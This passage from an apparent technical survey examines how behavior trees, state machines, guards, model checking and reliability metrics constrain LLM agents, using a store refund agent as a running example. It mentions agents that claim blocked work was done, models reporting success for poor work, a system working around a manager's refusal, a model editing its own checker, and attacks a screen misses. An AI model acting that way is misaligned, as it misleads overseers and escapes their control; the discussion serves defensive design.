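Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci (2026), in *BTGenBot-2*, trained a model with only one billion parameters to turn a task description and a list of robot actions into a tree. They started from 570 usable trees from real robot projects, had GPT-4o mini write variants, and ended up with 5,204 examples. The system then applies two checks:

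- Before the run, a program tests whether the tree has the right format and uses only allowed nodes and actions. If not, the model has to write it again.
- During the run, a program records what happened when a node failed. If the tree's own fallbacks and retries don't solve the problem, the model writes a new subtree, which has to pass the first check before it replaces the old one.

Izzo and colleagues tested the system on 52 simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, with and without an example tree in the prompt. They also added both checks to Claude Opus 4.1, a much larger general model from 2025:

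| Model and prompt | Completed without checks | Completed with checks |
|---|---|---|
| BTGenBot-2, no example | 44 of 52 | 47 of 52 |
| BTGenBot-2, one example | 48 of 52 | 51 of 52 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, no example | 34 of 52 | 40 of 52 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, one example | 44 of 52 | 46 of 52 |

The checks helped every time, although the test doesn't separate the effect of the first check from that of the repairs during the run. BTGenBot-2 had an advantage because it was trained on this kind of tree, and the general models are more than a year old, so the table is weak evidence of how current models would compare.

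The first check can show only that a tree is well formed. When BTGenBot-2 was given no example, the checks raised the share of its trees with correct format from 96% to 100%. The share whose logic matched the task, as judged by three experts, stayed at 94%. The model completed 12 of the 16 hardest tasks with or without the checks.

### A contract between the model and the robot

BTGenBot-2 receives its list of actions in the prompt. Salfity, Anderson and Pryor (2026), in *Contract-Grounded Behavior Tree Synthesis via Coding Agent*, have the robot supply this information, so the person giving the command doesn't need to know what the robot can do. A coding agent requests a contract from the robot's software:

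C = (K, O, R)

K is the library of skills and their parameters, O is the set of permitted control nodes, and R is an optional set of templates for common patterns. One template has the robot search several places in order until it finds an object. A developer writes the contract in advance.

The agent then writes and submits a tree. The robot's software checks that the tree is well formed, contains only permitted nodes and skills, and gives each skill parameters of the right type. If the tree fails a check, the agent receives the errors and can retry up to five times.

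Salfity and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the smaller open model Gemma 4 on 110 simulated tasks, with and without the templates:

| Model | Templates | Valid at first attempt | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | No | 108 | 101 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 110 | 106 |
| Gemma 4 | No | 97 | 55 |
| Gemma 4 | Yes | 99 | 91 |

Without templates, Gemma eventually produced a valid tree for 105 tasks, but 50 of those trees failed. Thirty-seven stopped with an error, for example because the robot tried to pick up an object while already holding one. The other 13 ran to the end without achieving the goal. Gemma had particular trouble with fallbacks. It failed all 12 tasks in which the robot had to search two places and put down what it found, but completed seven of them with templates. Much of its improvement thus came from structures that a person had written.

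The templates made little difference on a real robot, where both models completed most of the 14 navigation and detection tasks. Salfity and colleagues think the templates were less useful for the robot's different set of skills.

The agents also received ten requests that the robot could not carry out. In simulation, Sonnet refused seven and Gemma five, and on the real robot both refused seven. In most other cases, the agent wrote a valid tree for something similar. For instance, when asked to call an elevator, it might have the robot drive somewhere and wait. The contract ensured that the robot could execute the tree, but not that the tree did what the person wanted. Similarly, a refund agent with no action for sending replacements might write a valid tree that paid a refund instead.

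### When the model also writes the checker

People wrote the checks in both robot systems, but in *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) a model writes the check itself. This Google DeepMind paper deals with illegal moves in text games. Such moves had accounted for 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in a chess competition.

A language model writes a function that decides whether a move is legal. A program tests the function in the game, returns a sample of the errors and has the model revise the function. When the model proposes an illegal move during play, the function rejects it and the model tries again. After an average of 14.5 rounds of testing and revision, the functions prevented all illegal moves in new test runs of 145 games. With these functions, Gemini 2.5 Flash won 56.3% of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro in 16 two-player games and lost 38.2%.

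The model can also write a program that plays the whole game without further model calls. Across 16 one-player games, these programs earned an average reward of 0.870, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 with high reasoning. GPT-5.2 did better in five games and the programs in three, with eight ties. The programs cost almost nothing to run, while testing GPT-5.2 at two settings cost about $640.

These results depend on an environment that reliably rejects illegal actions. A chess game rejects any illegal move, and the mistake does no harm. But a payment system may accept an improper refund without an error message, so a model that learned its rules from such feedback could learn that such refunds are allowed.

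### ReAcTree: an agent that adds branches as it works

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ReAcTree*, let the tree grow during the run. It starts as a single node, in which a model works on the whole task. ReAct had enlarged the set of actions A with the set of possible thoughts L. ReAcTree adds a third set E, so the model chooses from

A ∪ L ∪ E

Each element of E is a control node with a list of subgoals in ordinary language. If the model chooses one, the program attaches the control node to the tree and creates a new agent node for each subgoal. Each agent node has its own context and can act, think or divide its subgoal further. When it finishes, it returns success or failure to the control node above it.

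The three types of control node are sequence, fallback and parallel. Sequences and fallbacks work as usual. A parallel node runs all its children one after another and returns the majority result. Unlike a game's behavior tree, the program does not keep re-checking earlier branches, because an agent node returns a result only when it has finished.

In one test, the agent had to put wine and juice on a coffee table. The model created a parallel node with a subgoal for each drink, then used fallbacks to search different rooms. It found the wine in a bedroom, while a ReAct agent never left the kitchen.

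The main benchmark, WAH-NL, has 100 test tasks in simulated homes where the agent can't see everything at once. Both ReAct and ReAcTree could draw on examples from earlier runs. Choi and colleagues also tested both with a shared memory that recorded where the agent had seen each object. The table gives the share of tasks completed:

| Model | ReAct | ReAcTree | ReAct, shared memory | ReAcTree, shared memory |
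|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion parameters | 26% | 48% | 31% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 30% | 32% | 33% | 58% |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | 33% | 49% | 33% | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 10% | 18% | 13% | 37% |

ReAcTree beat ReAct with every model, but the size of the gain varied. With the larger Llama model, the gain was only 2 percentage points until the agent also had the shared memory. Without either kind of memory, the largest Qwen model completed 31% of the tasks with ReAcTree and 13% with ReAct, so dividing the task helped by itself, but the smallest Qwen model completed only 2% with ReAcTree and 7% with ReAct. ReAcTree also did better on ALFRED, a set of shorter household tasks, though by smaller margins.

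Removing just the parallel node from ReAcTree made no difference to the largest Qwen model's success rate, but removing fallbacks as well, which left only sequences, lowered it from 61% to 46%. ReAcTree was also slower than ReAct, taking an average of 199 seconds compared with 109 on 19 tasks that both agents completed with the larger Llama model.

Of 39 failed runs with the largest Qwen model, only four involved missing or wrong subgoals. More often, the agent searched badly, confused objects or received a vague instruction. But the benchmark's tasks are fairly easy to divide into subgoals, and ReAcTree cannot correct a wrong division.

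### LLM-HBT: a failed condition as a new task

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-HBT*, extend a behavior tree only when something fails. Their system controls teams of different robots. People define each robot's actions in advance, with preconditions and effects much like those in GOAP. A run goes as follows:

1. A language model turns the instruction into conditions, such as the apple being in the robot arm's grip, and the program assembles them into a tree.
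2. The robots run their trees, and the program records any condition that fails.
3. The robot first looks for an action of its own that would make the condition true. If it has none, a central program asks the model which other robot could help.
4. The program builds a subtree around the chosen action and inserts it into that robot's tree.
5. If a precondition of the new action fails, the process repeats.

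In a café, for example, a fixed robot arm had to put a bottle on the counter, but a person was holding the bottle out of its reach. The system therefore gave a wheeled robot a subtree for fetching the bottle. The two robots completed this task in all ten trials.

Wang and colleagues also simulated 60 tasks, 20 each for teams of one, two and three robots. They compared LLM-HBT with MCTS, which searches through possible action sequences, and with a version of MCTS that used a language model. LLM-HBT completed every task. The other two methods completed 95% and 90% of the tasks with one robot, and both completed 55% with two. With three robots, both completed 40% according to the results for individual tasks, but a summary table in the same paper gives 35%.

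Wang and colleagues acknowledge that LLM-HBT's perfect score is partly due to its freedom to extend the tree until it finds a solution. The other methods had a limit on how far they could search. The evidence that LLM-HBT is also more efficient is weaker. On the eight three-robot tasks that all the methods completed, it needed an average of 5.6 steps, while the others needed 5.1.

Treating failure as something to fix can also be wrong. Suppose a manager refuses a $180 refund, so the condition ManagerApproved? fails. The agent should stop, but a system like LLM-HBT would look for another way to make the condition true, perhaps by asking a second manager. Designers using this method need to mark which failures the model may work around and which are final.

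Systems also differ in how much of the tree they rewrite. BTGenBot-2 replaces only the subtree that failed. *Towards Zero-Knowledge Task Planning via a Language-based Approach* (2026) has the model revise the whole tree for the current subtask after an error or when the tree finishes without reaching its goal. The model may use only the allowed actions and conditions.

### State machines learned from recorded runs

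A language model can design a state machine from a description of a task. *MetaAgent* (2025) does this for teams of agents, then has a model decide whether to merge each pair of states. The opposite approach is to let an agent work freely, then extract a state machine from its actions.

*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) builds state machines from recorded agent runs, using a simple algorithm that doesn't call a language model. The algorithm labels each step of a run with an activity, such as "search" or "edit", and creates one state for each activity. It adds a transition wherever one activity directly followed another, and removes most transitions that occurred only once. The machines built from twelve public collections of runs had between 7 and 43 states.

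The machines make two kinds of prediction:

- **The next step.** When Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini the usual continuations from the current state, it predicted the next activity of a retail agent 65.1% of the time. With descriptions of successful workflows it managed 52.9%, and with neither it managed 27.6%.
- **Failure.** A separate program used features such as how often a run visited each state and how unusual its transitions were. It ranked a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one up to 94% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For a coding agent the figure was 80%.

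The predictions are less useful for stopping a run early. A monitor for the coding agent scored 0.904 on F1, a measure that combines missed failures and false alarms. Because 84.3% of the runs failed, stopping every run would have scored higher, at 0.914.

Cho and colleagues also built one machine from the runs of four language models on the same tasks, and it fitted those runs perfectly. They take this as evidence that the tools, tasks and prompts shape the order of an agent's actions more than the model does. A perfect fit is to be expected, though, because the machine was built from the same runs. It is better evidence that the machines built separately for each model shared most of their transitions.

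In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) grouped steps by the risk of failure that follows them instead of by activity. They then checked a learned state machine against five rules for a retail agent and confirmed the violations in the original records. Of 265 runs that the benchmark had counted as successful, 21 had broken a rule.

Learned machines describe an agent but don't control it. A designer can use them to find transitions to investigate, but a transition is not acceptable just because it is common. If the refund agent had often accepted a customer's comment as approval, going straight from LookUpOrder to IssueRefund would appear in its machine as normal behavior.

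### What the designer still controls

A tree that a model writes in advance can be inspected in the same way as one that a person writes. In *From Dialogue to Execution*, the tree for a kitchen robot listed every step, so the developers could multiply the steps' success rates before the robot moved. They estimated a 34% chance of completing an order that required two strawberries and a 6% chance of completing one that required six. With such an estimate, staff can take over the difficult step from the start.

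Nobody can make this calculation in advance for a complete ReAcTree run, because the tree doesn't exist yet. In exchange, the agent can adapt to what it finds. It is unclear whether this trade is worthwhile, because the tests of ReAcTree and LLM-HBT did not include a comparison with trees that designers had written for the same tasks. A well-made search branch in such a tree might also have found the wine.

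Developers can also let the model change its control structure between runs. In *Self-Harness* (2026), an agent studies its failures and proposes small changes to its own harness. This is slower than adding a branch in the middle of a task, but the system tests each change for new errors before accepting it. The accepted changes improved results for all nine combinations of model and benchmark, including on tasks the agent had not used to develop them.

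In all the systems that build trees, people still choose the leaves. This prevents the model from inventing an action, but it may not prevent a harmful combination. For the $180 coffee machine, a model could write this tree:

```
Sequence
├─ LookUpOrder
├─ IssueRefund
└─ ReplyToCustomer
```

The tree is well formed and contains only allowed actions, so it would pass the kind of check that BTGenBot-2 uses, but it would pay $180 without a manager's approval. A guard inside IssueRefund would prevent this no matter how the model arranged the leaves, even if it added the branch during the run. LLM-HBT's preconditions work similarly, since they belong to the actions rather than to a particular tree.

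Some rules apply to the whole tree. If the store requires a reply to every customer, a check inside IssueRefund won't help when the model leaves out ReplyToCustomer. The developer needs a checker that examines every path. *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) offers one for behavior trees. The developer describes the tree and states rules about the order of events, and the program checks whether the tree can break them. If the tree changes during a run, the new version needs another check before the run continues.

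The designer loses this control if the model can also rewrite the leaves or the checker, because the model could then remove the guard from IssueRefund. A store that lets a model write its refund procedure should keep the payment code and the checker where the model can't edit them.

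## What the structure can and cannot guarantee

Checks that the model can't edit make an agent more predictable, but "predictable" can mean four different things. For the refund agent, they are:

- It takes only permitted actions, so it never pays more than $100 without a manager's approval.
- It takes them in the right order, so it confirms a refund only after paying it.
- It does each step well, so the manager gets an accurate description of the case.
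- It behaves the same way every time it gets the same request.

The structure lets a developer prove which actions the agent can take and in what order, whatever the model writes. How well the agent does each step depends on the model. The structure can make repeated runs more alike, but they can still differ wherever the model's answer affects what happens next.

### Checking the refund rule on every path

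In the refund agent's behavior tree, LookUpOrder has to succeed before anything else can happen. The tick then takes one of three routes:

| AmountAtMost100? | ManagerApproved? | Next node |
|---|---|---|
| Success | No tick | IssueRefund |
| Failure | Success | IssueRefund |
| Failure | Failure | AskManager |

If a small payment fails, the tick continues to ManagerApproved? and reaches the other IssueRefund only if that condition succeeds, so every payment requires a successful check. The proof does not depend on the model, provided that code carries out both checks and IssueRefund pays exactly the amount the tree checked.

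The guarantee covers only the rule as the developer wrote it. A customer could split a $180 claim into two claims of $90 for the same order, and the agent would pay both without asking a manager. To prevent this, AmountAtMost100? would have to test the total claimed for the order.

Several agents can cause the same problem together. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) gives the example of two agents that share a budget of $100,000. One proposes to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Each amount is within the budget, but the total exceeds it, and neither agent can see what the other is doing. In Sterling's design, agents only propose changes, and a single program with access to the whole state accepts or rejects them. Sterling proves that accepted changes never break a stated rule, whatever the agents propose, but the program also enforces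 rules that are badly written.

Enforcing order in code can make a large difference. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested agents on conversations of 44 turns about a project. The user asked for steps out of order, canceled one and sometimes mentioned a finished step again. The agent had to carry out each permitted step exactly once. On projects with ten steps, the model Qwen3-235B got the whole conversation right this often:

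| What the agent had | Without reasoning at each turn | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 38% | 80% |
| An accurate checklist | 55% | 80% |
| An instruction at each turn | 84% | 88% |
| An instruction, and a program that rejected wrong steps | 98% | 95% |

The checklist often failed because the agent repeated steps that the list showed as done. Reasoning greatly reduced the program's advantage, so a stronger model may need this kind of enforcement less often. A language model wrote the program's rules after reading the project description, which makes the program's high scores more impressive but also means that no designer had fixed the rules in advance.

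### Rules about what must always or never happen

A behavior tree runs for many ticks, so the developer also needs rules that cover all of them. Temporal logic is a notation for such rules. With G for "always" and F for "eventually", two rules for a refund agent could be:

- G (IssueRefund → amount ≤ 100 ∨ approved)
- G (request → F reply)

The payment rule is a safety rule, which a single bad event can violate, while the reply rule is a liveness rule, which requires that something good eventually happens.

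BehaVerify, a checker by Serbinowska and colleagues, turns a behavior tree, its variables and the possible changes in its surroundings into a mathematical model. The model checker nuXmv then searches every state the tree can reach and either confirms that a given rule holds or returns a counterexample, a series of ticks that breaks the rule.

In one example, a drone flies one cell north, south, east or west at each tick, and the choice is left open. The drone can reach its goal from every state, but it is not guaranteed to, because it could fly north and south forever. Similarly, an agent handling a large refund may wait forever for a manager's answer, although a payment always remains possible. A developer who wants to guarantee an answer needs a time limit after which somebody else takes over the case.

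Ordinary temporal logic describes the order of events but doesn't measure time in seconds. *Formalizing the Execution Context of Behavior Trees for Runtime Verification* (2021) uses a timed version to express rules such as "the robot must head for its charger within thirty seconds of a low-battery signal." It derives monitors from these rules to check for violations while the robot runs.

Checking a large tree is practical if the developer limits its variables. BehaVerify treats each tick as a single step, so the size of the search depends on the possible values of the variables and not directly on the number of nodes. It checked one kind of rule on a tree with 2,055 nodes in 2.24 seconds. When Serbinowska and colleagues made it treat every visit to a node as a separate step, it reached the five-minute limit on a tree with 519 nodes. For the refund agent, the developer could reduce the possible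 values by storing only whether the amount is above $100.

Such a search can find mistakes that people overlook. Serbinowska and colleagues rebuilt a published tree for a drone as closely as their tool allowed, and added a rule that the drone must land when its battery is critical. The tree broke this rule because it had nodes with memory, so it could resume its response to an earlier low-battery warning and skip the check for a critical battery. The original specification had no such rule, so the tool used by the tree's developers did not check for the problem.

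#### Adding a neural network to the proof

BehaVerify can also check trees with small neural networks in their leaves. Serbinowska and colleagues trained two networks to steer a drone around 22 obstacles on a grid of 10 by 10 cells. The networks took the positions of the drone and its goal as input, which gives only 10,000 combinations. BehaVerify ran the networks on all of them and stored the outputs in a table.

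One network had learned its training data perfectly, and the other had an accuracy of 99.95%. Neither could steer the drone into an obstacle, but only the first always got it to the goal. The second sometimes made the drone stop. Because the drone was then in the same position at the next tick, the network made the same error again, and the drone stayed stuck forever.

A developer can't make such a table for a language model, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible messages of just 20 tokens. The developer can instead have the checker try every answer that the tree accepts from the model, such as "yes" and "no" for the condition DescribesDamage?. A safety rule that passes this test holds no matter how badly the model judges. Liveness rules often fail it, because the checker also considers a model that always gives the least helpful answer.

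### Keeping guarantees when a learned controller takes over

Sprague and Ögren (2018), in *Adding Neural Network Controllers to Behavior Trees without Destroying Performance Guarantees*, found a way to guarantee both safety and completion with an unreliable learned controller. They surround it with two controllers that people have designed and analyzed:

```
Sequence
├─ Fallback
│  ├─ SafetyOK?
│  └─ EmergencyController
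├─ Fallback
│  ├─ TimeLeft?
│  └─ BackupController
└─ LearnedController
```

If the system gets too close to danger, the emergency controller takes over. If the learned controller has used up its time, the backup controller finishes the task. Otherwise, the learned controller runs.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions. Let x be the state of the system, such as its position and speed, and f(x) its state one tick later.

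- The learned and backup controllers move the system less than a distance d per tick: ‖f(x) − x‖ < d.
- A buffer zone at least d wide surrounds the area in which SafetyOK? succeeds. From anywhere in this zone, the emergency controller can avoid the danger and bring the system back within a limited time.
- From the place where the emergency controller hands over, the backup controller reaches the goal within a limited time, and the emergency controller does not keep interrupting it.
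- The learned and backup controllers have the same goal.
- TimeLeft? fails after a fixed time τ.

The learned controller can't cross the buffer zone in a single tick, so the next safety check always comes in time. After time τ, only the two analyzed controllers can act, and together they reach the goal. The learned controller therefore adds at most τ to the guaranteed finishing time.

Sprague and Ögren simulated a cart that has to swing a hanging pole upright and balance it. They trained a neural network on 354,918 examples of nearly ideal control. The total force over time, a measure of effort, was 3.73 newton-seconds for the network alone, 8.40 for the backup controller and 4.48 for the whole tree. The guarantees added about 20% to the effort the network used alone, but the tree still used just over half as much as the backup controller.

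#### Which assumptions a language model meets

Sprague and Ögren wrote about controllers for physical movement, so applying their conditions to a language model is an inference. The answer depends on what the model can do from its leaf:

| Assumption | Model that drafts a reply | Model that can call IssueRefund |
|---|---|---|
| Each step is small | Yes, a draft changes nothing outside the agent | No, one call can pay the full amount |
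| The emergency controller can recover | Yes, the harness can delete the draft | Only before the payment |
| Code can enforce a time limit | Yes | Yes, but it can't undo a call already made |
| A reliable backup has the same goal | A standard reply may be enough | A person can take over, but may not act in time |
| Code can recognize the goal | Partly, as it can check the amount but not every statement | Yes, from the payment record |

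A refund has no buffer zone because the amount goes from zero to $180 in one step. A safety check on the next tick would come too late, so the check has to run before IssueRefund, as a guard does.

The assumption that a backup exists is the hardest to meet on open tasks, because developers often choose a language model when they have no reliable program for the job. Without a backup, the tree can still prevent forbidden actions but cannot guarantee that the agent finishes.

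Retrying can sometimes replace the backup. Ögren and Sprague consider a tree with N stages in which each transition goes forward with a probability of at least p, and an error only sends the system back to an earlier stage. They show that the system eventually reaches the goal, and that the expected number of transitions is at most N / pᴺ. With five stages and p = 0.95, that bound is about 6.5. But the tree has to detect each error, the error has to be reversible, and the chance of success must not drop to zero. The drone that got stuck violated this last condition, as would a language model that misreads a message the same way every time.

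### When a model checks the condition

A language model that checks a condition will sometimes be wrong. In Kelley's password experiment, one agent with a screening condition stopped 115 of 120 attacks. If an attacker makes 50 attempts, and each has the same independent chance of getting through, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (115/120)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.88

Real attempts aren't fully independent. Repeating a message that the screen has already caught may achieve nothing, while an attacker who learns from each failure may succeed more often than independent attempts would. Still, a screen with a 96% success rate can look good in a test and be a poor defense against somebody who keeps trying.

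A second screen helps only if it catches attacks that the first one misses. Two independent screens of this quality would let through one attack in 576, and the chance of a breach in 50 attempts would fall to about 8%. If both use the same model and miss the same attacks, the chance stays at 88%.

The screen can also block harmless messages, which may be far more common than attacks. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages to the store are attacks, and the screen blocks 96 of them and 5% of the harmless messages. It then blocks 495 harmless messages, so about five out of six blocked messages are harmless.

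Zhang and colleagues directly tested how such errors spread. At each turn, a model had to determine which project step the user meant, and the program used its answer to accept or reject actions. When another model reworded the requests, the share of correct matches fell from 100% to about 98%, and the share of conversations without any mistake fell from 100% to 78%. Agents that had only the transcript or the checklist did no worse with the new wording. Because the program made the agent depend on the model's answer at every turn, a small error rate per turn led to mistakes in more than a fifth of conversations.

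On another test, PM-Bench, the agent has to recognize from ordinary text when a planned task is due. With the smaller model Qwen3.6-35B, a program that enforced the model's own judgment rejected about 22 actions per run, including 17 correct actions. The agent scored 0.55, compared with 0.63 when it had only the conversation. Enforcement is therefore a poor choice for a condition that a model often misjudges, unless wrongly accepting an action would do much more harm than wrongly rejecting one.

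### When a step succeeds but the work is poor

An agent can also follow every rule and still do the wrong thing. Zhang and colleagues built a program from an airline's written policy and used it to block forbidden changes to bookings. Qwen3-235B then completed 54% of the customer service tasks, up from 39%, and none of its changes broke a rule. It still made a wrong change in 35% of the conversations, down from 54%. The policy allowed the remaining wrong changes, but they weren't what the task required.

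In a behavior tree, a return value can hide such an error. The tree treats a careful answer and a careless one alike if both return success. For example, if ReplyToCustomer returns success as soon as the message is sent, the tree will finish normally even when the message contains false information.

A model that reports its own status could also return success for work it had done badly, and the tree would continue, with its sequences and guards all working as designed.

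Only a separate test of the result could stop the run. For code, the developer can run tests that the model hasn't seen, but a person may have to read a customer's original complaint to check a summary of it.

A guard can even cause a false report. In the project conversations, the program rejected 86 actions by Qwen3.6-35B, and in 70 cases the agent's reply read as if it had done the work. The program reported each rejection only at the next turn. When Zhang and colleagues had it report rejections immediately, none of the 89 replies that followed a rejection contained this error. The refund agent's harness should likewise report a blocked payment to the model before the model writes to the customer.

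### When the guard's information is wrong

Even a guard in ordinary code tests only a record of the world, which can be wrong. BT-Agent's guard PositionKnown? can succeed when the robot's position estimate is wrong. ManagerApproved? can succeed because someone else used the manager's account.

Proofs about trees also depend on assumptions about timing. BehaVerify assumes that nothing in the environment changes during a tick. In a real store, a manager could withdraw an approval between the check and the payment. A developer can close this gap by having the payment system check the approval again in the same transaction as the payment.

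A lost message is more troublesome because it can cause a duplicate refund. Suppose the payment system pays $60 but its confirmation never arrives. The store's record still shows no refund, so OrderRefunded? fails and the agent pays again. The $100 rule allows both payments. The developer can prevent the duplicate by giving each refund a unique number and having the payment system reject any number it has already used.

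Zhang and colleagues measured how sensitive an agent can be to wrong records. They introduced random errors into the program's lists of finished steps and dependencies between steps. Without added errors, 98% of the conversations had no mistakes. This fell to 72% with an average of about 0.8 added errors per conversation, 41% with 1.9 and 6% with 6.5. A single step wrongly marked as done always ruined the run, because the program then blocked work that the user still needed.

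This test used random errors and had no way to override the program, so a real system could recover more often. It still shows why people need a way to contest a guard's result. If IssueRefund fails its check because of an outdated record, a staff member should be able to correct the record and restart the agent.

### How often repeated runs agree

An agent that succeeds once may fail the next time it gets the same request. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) measures this with passᵏ, the probability that all k runs of a task succeed. If each run succeeds with probability p and the runs are independent,

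passᵏ = pᵏ

An agent with a 90% success rate would then succeed eight times in a row with a probability of 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

This formula can mislead when people apply it to an average over many tasks, because some tasks are easy and others are almost impossible. On the easy tasks in *ORAgentBench* (2026), a test of planning and scheduling problems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded in 39.6% of runs. Cubing that figure gives 6%, but the agent solved 21.9% of the tasks in all three runs.

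Agreement between runs also doesn't guarantee success. In *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the same outcome in all three runs on 93% of a set of database tasks, passing 65% of the tasks every time and failing 28% every time. Another run would rarely have helped with the failures.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates consistent outcomes from consistent steps and consistent costs. An agent that reaches the right result by a different path each time may not bother the customer, but it is harder to audit.

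#### Free-form agents

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how much agents' steps vary without a fixed workflow. Six models carried out 19 office tasks ten times each, using tools that always gave the same answer to the same call. The order of tool calls was 87% similar on average, and the arguments, such as search terms and dates, were 69% similar. The final messages were identical in fewer than 5% of the comparisons.

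Differences in the order of tool calls predicted failure, but differences in their arguments did not. Agents got 90.2% of runs right when the order was most consistent and 61.2% when it was least consistent. All six models are now old, so these percentages are weak evidence about current agents.

The average similarity can also hide an important difference. Suppose one run of the refund agent uses LookUpOrder, AskManager, IssueRefund and ReplyToCustomer, and another leaves out AskManager. The runs count as 75% similar because they share three of four steps, but the second issues a refund without the manager's approval.

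#### Agents with a fixed workflow

Dhage (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, compared the same agents with and without a state machine. Two small open models calculated expected losses on loans and classified clauses in a contract. Each task had four stages in a fixed order, and in the state machine each stage allowed only one tool. A third version also required the model to submit a plan in a set format before it could use any tools. The table shows how many of 100 runs had exactly the most common record of plan, steps and output:

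| Task and model | No state machine | State machine | State machine and checked plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, Qwen-2.5-7B | 91 | 93 | 98 |
| Contract, Qwen-2.5-7B | 79 | 68 | 100 |
| Loans, Gemma-3-27B | 42 | 55 | 100 |
| Contract, Gemma-3-27B | 56 | 38 | 100 |

The state machine alone made two of the four results worse. Dhage traced this to the wording of the plans. The agents already used nearly the same tools in the same order and produced nearly the same output, but one plan might contain "load_document" and another "Load Document". With the checked plan, the harness recorded a standard version instead of the model's wording. Much of the improvement therefore came from no longer recording a harmless difference.

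The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a state machine makes an agent act more consistently. The tasks were so simple that at least 97% of the runs succeeded without one. With the checked plan, Qwen was 14% to 25% faster than with the free-form agents, and Gemma was 41% to 47% slower.

*FlowScout* (2026) builds an explicit workflow of tool calls from the results of earlier runs. Its scores varied 62% less than a ReAct agent's, averaged over finance, sports, travel and weather tasks. Variation is measured as the spread of the scores divided by their average, so some of the decline may come from higher scores. According to the paper, the workflows are not fully deterministic.

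A fixed order of steps would prevent the refund agent from skipping AskManager in some runs but not others. But if a model decides whether a complaint describes damage, the same complaint could still lead to a refund one day and a refusal the next. The store can make this less likely by saving the first answer and reusing it for that complaint, but if the first answer was wrong, the agent will repeat the mistake every time.

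### The case for layered contracts

A complete agent combines rules that developers can prove with judgments whose reliability they can only measure. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that such an agent needs three separate layers of checks because the information needed for the checks becomes available at different times.

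In their example, a care robot has to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18. Before it moves, the first layer checks its plan against the caregiver's request and the home's rules. Once the robot has information about its surroundings, the second layer removes the visit to room 15 because the room is closed for a medical procedure. While the robot is moving, the third layer stops it when a resident steps into the corridor, a hazard that could not have been found by checking the plan alone.

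Each layer has a contract, which promises a guarantee with a certain probability if its assumption holds. The guarantee of one layer is the assumption of the next. The probability that all three hold is

P(safe) = P(plan) × P(situation | plan) × P(movement | plan, situation)

Even if a developer knows only how reliable each layer is by itself, and not how their failures are related, P(safe) is at least the sum of the three probabilities minus 2. Three layers that are each 99% reliable are therefore at least 97% reliable together.

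Another bound in the paper is wrong. It takes this sum, adds the probability that both layers fail for each pair of layers, and presents the result as a minimum. Suppose all three layers use the same model and always fail together, in 5% of runs. The formula then gives a minimum of 100%, while the true figure is 95%. This error matters because a shared model is a likely cause of shared failures.

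Bensalem and colleagues consider the objection that exact guarantees are better than probabilities. They reply that a complete agent can't have exact guarantees, because the model's output varies and sensors are imperfect. This is right for the agent as a whole, but some individual rules can be guaranteed. Sterling, whose paper doesn't respond to theirs, shows that a program can enforce stated rules exactly even when the agents' proposals are arbitrary. A store can likewise prove that its approval rule is always enforced and measure how often the model describes a case correctly, without combining the two into one probability.

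They accept that three layers add delay and limit their proposal to agents that have time to plan. They acknowledge that nobody yet has a good way to estimate the probabilities. The steps of a run depend on each other, which rules out standard statistical methods, and each new version of the model requires new measurements. The numbers in their worked example are only illustrations.

The need for three layers is also less clear in software than in a robot. A single check just before IssueRefund can read the store's policy, the order and the manager's approval together. Earlier checks still save work and help a developer find where something went wrong, but they aren't needed to enforce the payment rule.

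The contracts cover safety but not usefulness. Bensalem and colleagues point out that a layer could meet its contract by blocking every action. For example, a refund agent that never paid anyone would comply with the $100 rule.

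## Tasks the designer did not foresee

In extreme cases a structure blocks every action, but more often it handles the requests its designer foresaw and mishandles some of the others. This matters most on open tasks, where nobody can list the situations, useful actions or conditions for success in advance. Customer service is one example, because customers can ask for anything.

### A million situations from 20 facts

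Suppose 20 yes-or-no facts can affect a refund, such as whether the parcel arrived, whether the customer has opened it and whether the item was on sale. These facts can combine into 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 situations. A designer who spent one minute on each would need almost nine years of full-time work, and each additional fact would double the number of situations.

Each rule depends on only a few facts, so designers don't write a separate rule for every situation. If one of the 20 true-or-false facts is whether the amount is at most $100, the condition AmountAtMost100? succeeds in 524,288 situations, but the designer writes it only once. The planner in F.E.A.R. used just 17 variables to represent a character's whole situation.

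Because the rules leave out so much, the agent nearly always has something to do next. But it may do the same thing in two situations that differ in a way the designer never considered. Tests find only some of these cases, since a thousand different tests would cover less than 0.1% of the combinations, although some combinations are far more common than others. The designer may also have missed facts that matter beyond the 20 counted here, because a customer can always bring up another.

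### A refund combined with an exchange

A customer finds a $180 coffee machine too big and wants to exchange it for a $60 model and get the other $120 back. The store would agree if the customer returned the old machine first, but the designer of its refund agent planned only for refunds.

The state machine has no state for exchanges, but it doesn't stop. LookUpOrder returns a price above $100, so the agent moves to Approval and asks the manager, who agrees. The agent then pays $120, writes to the customer and closes the case. Every transition was allowed, yet the customer now has $120 and the big machine, and nobody has ordered the small one. If the harness accepts only refunds of the full price, the payment fails and the case goes to HandOver, which is a better result but happens only by luck.

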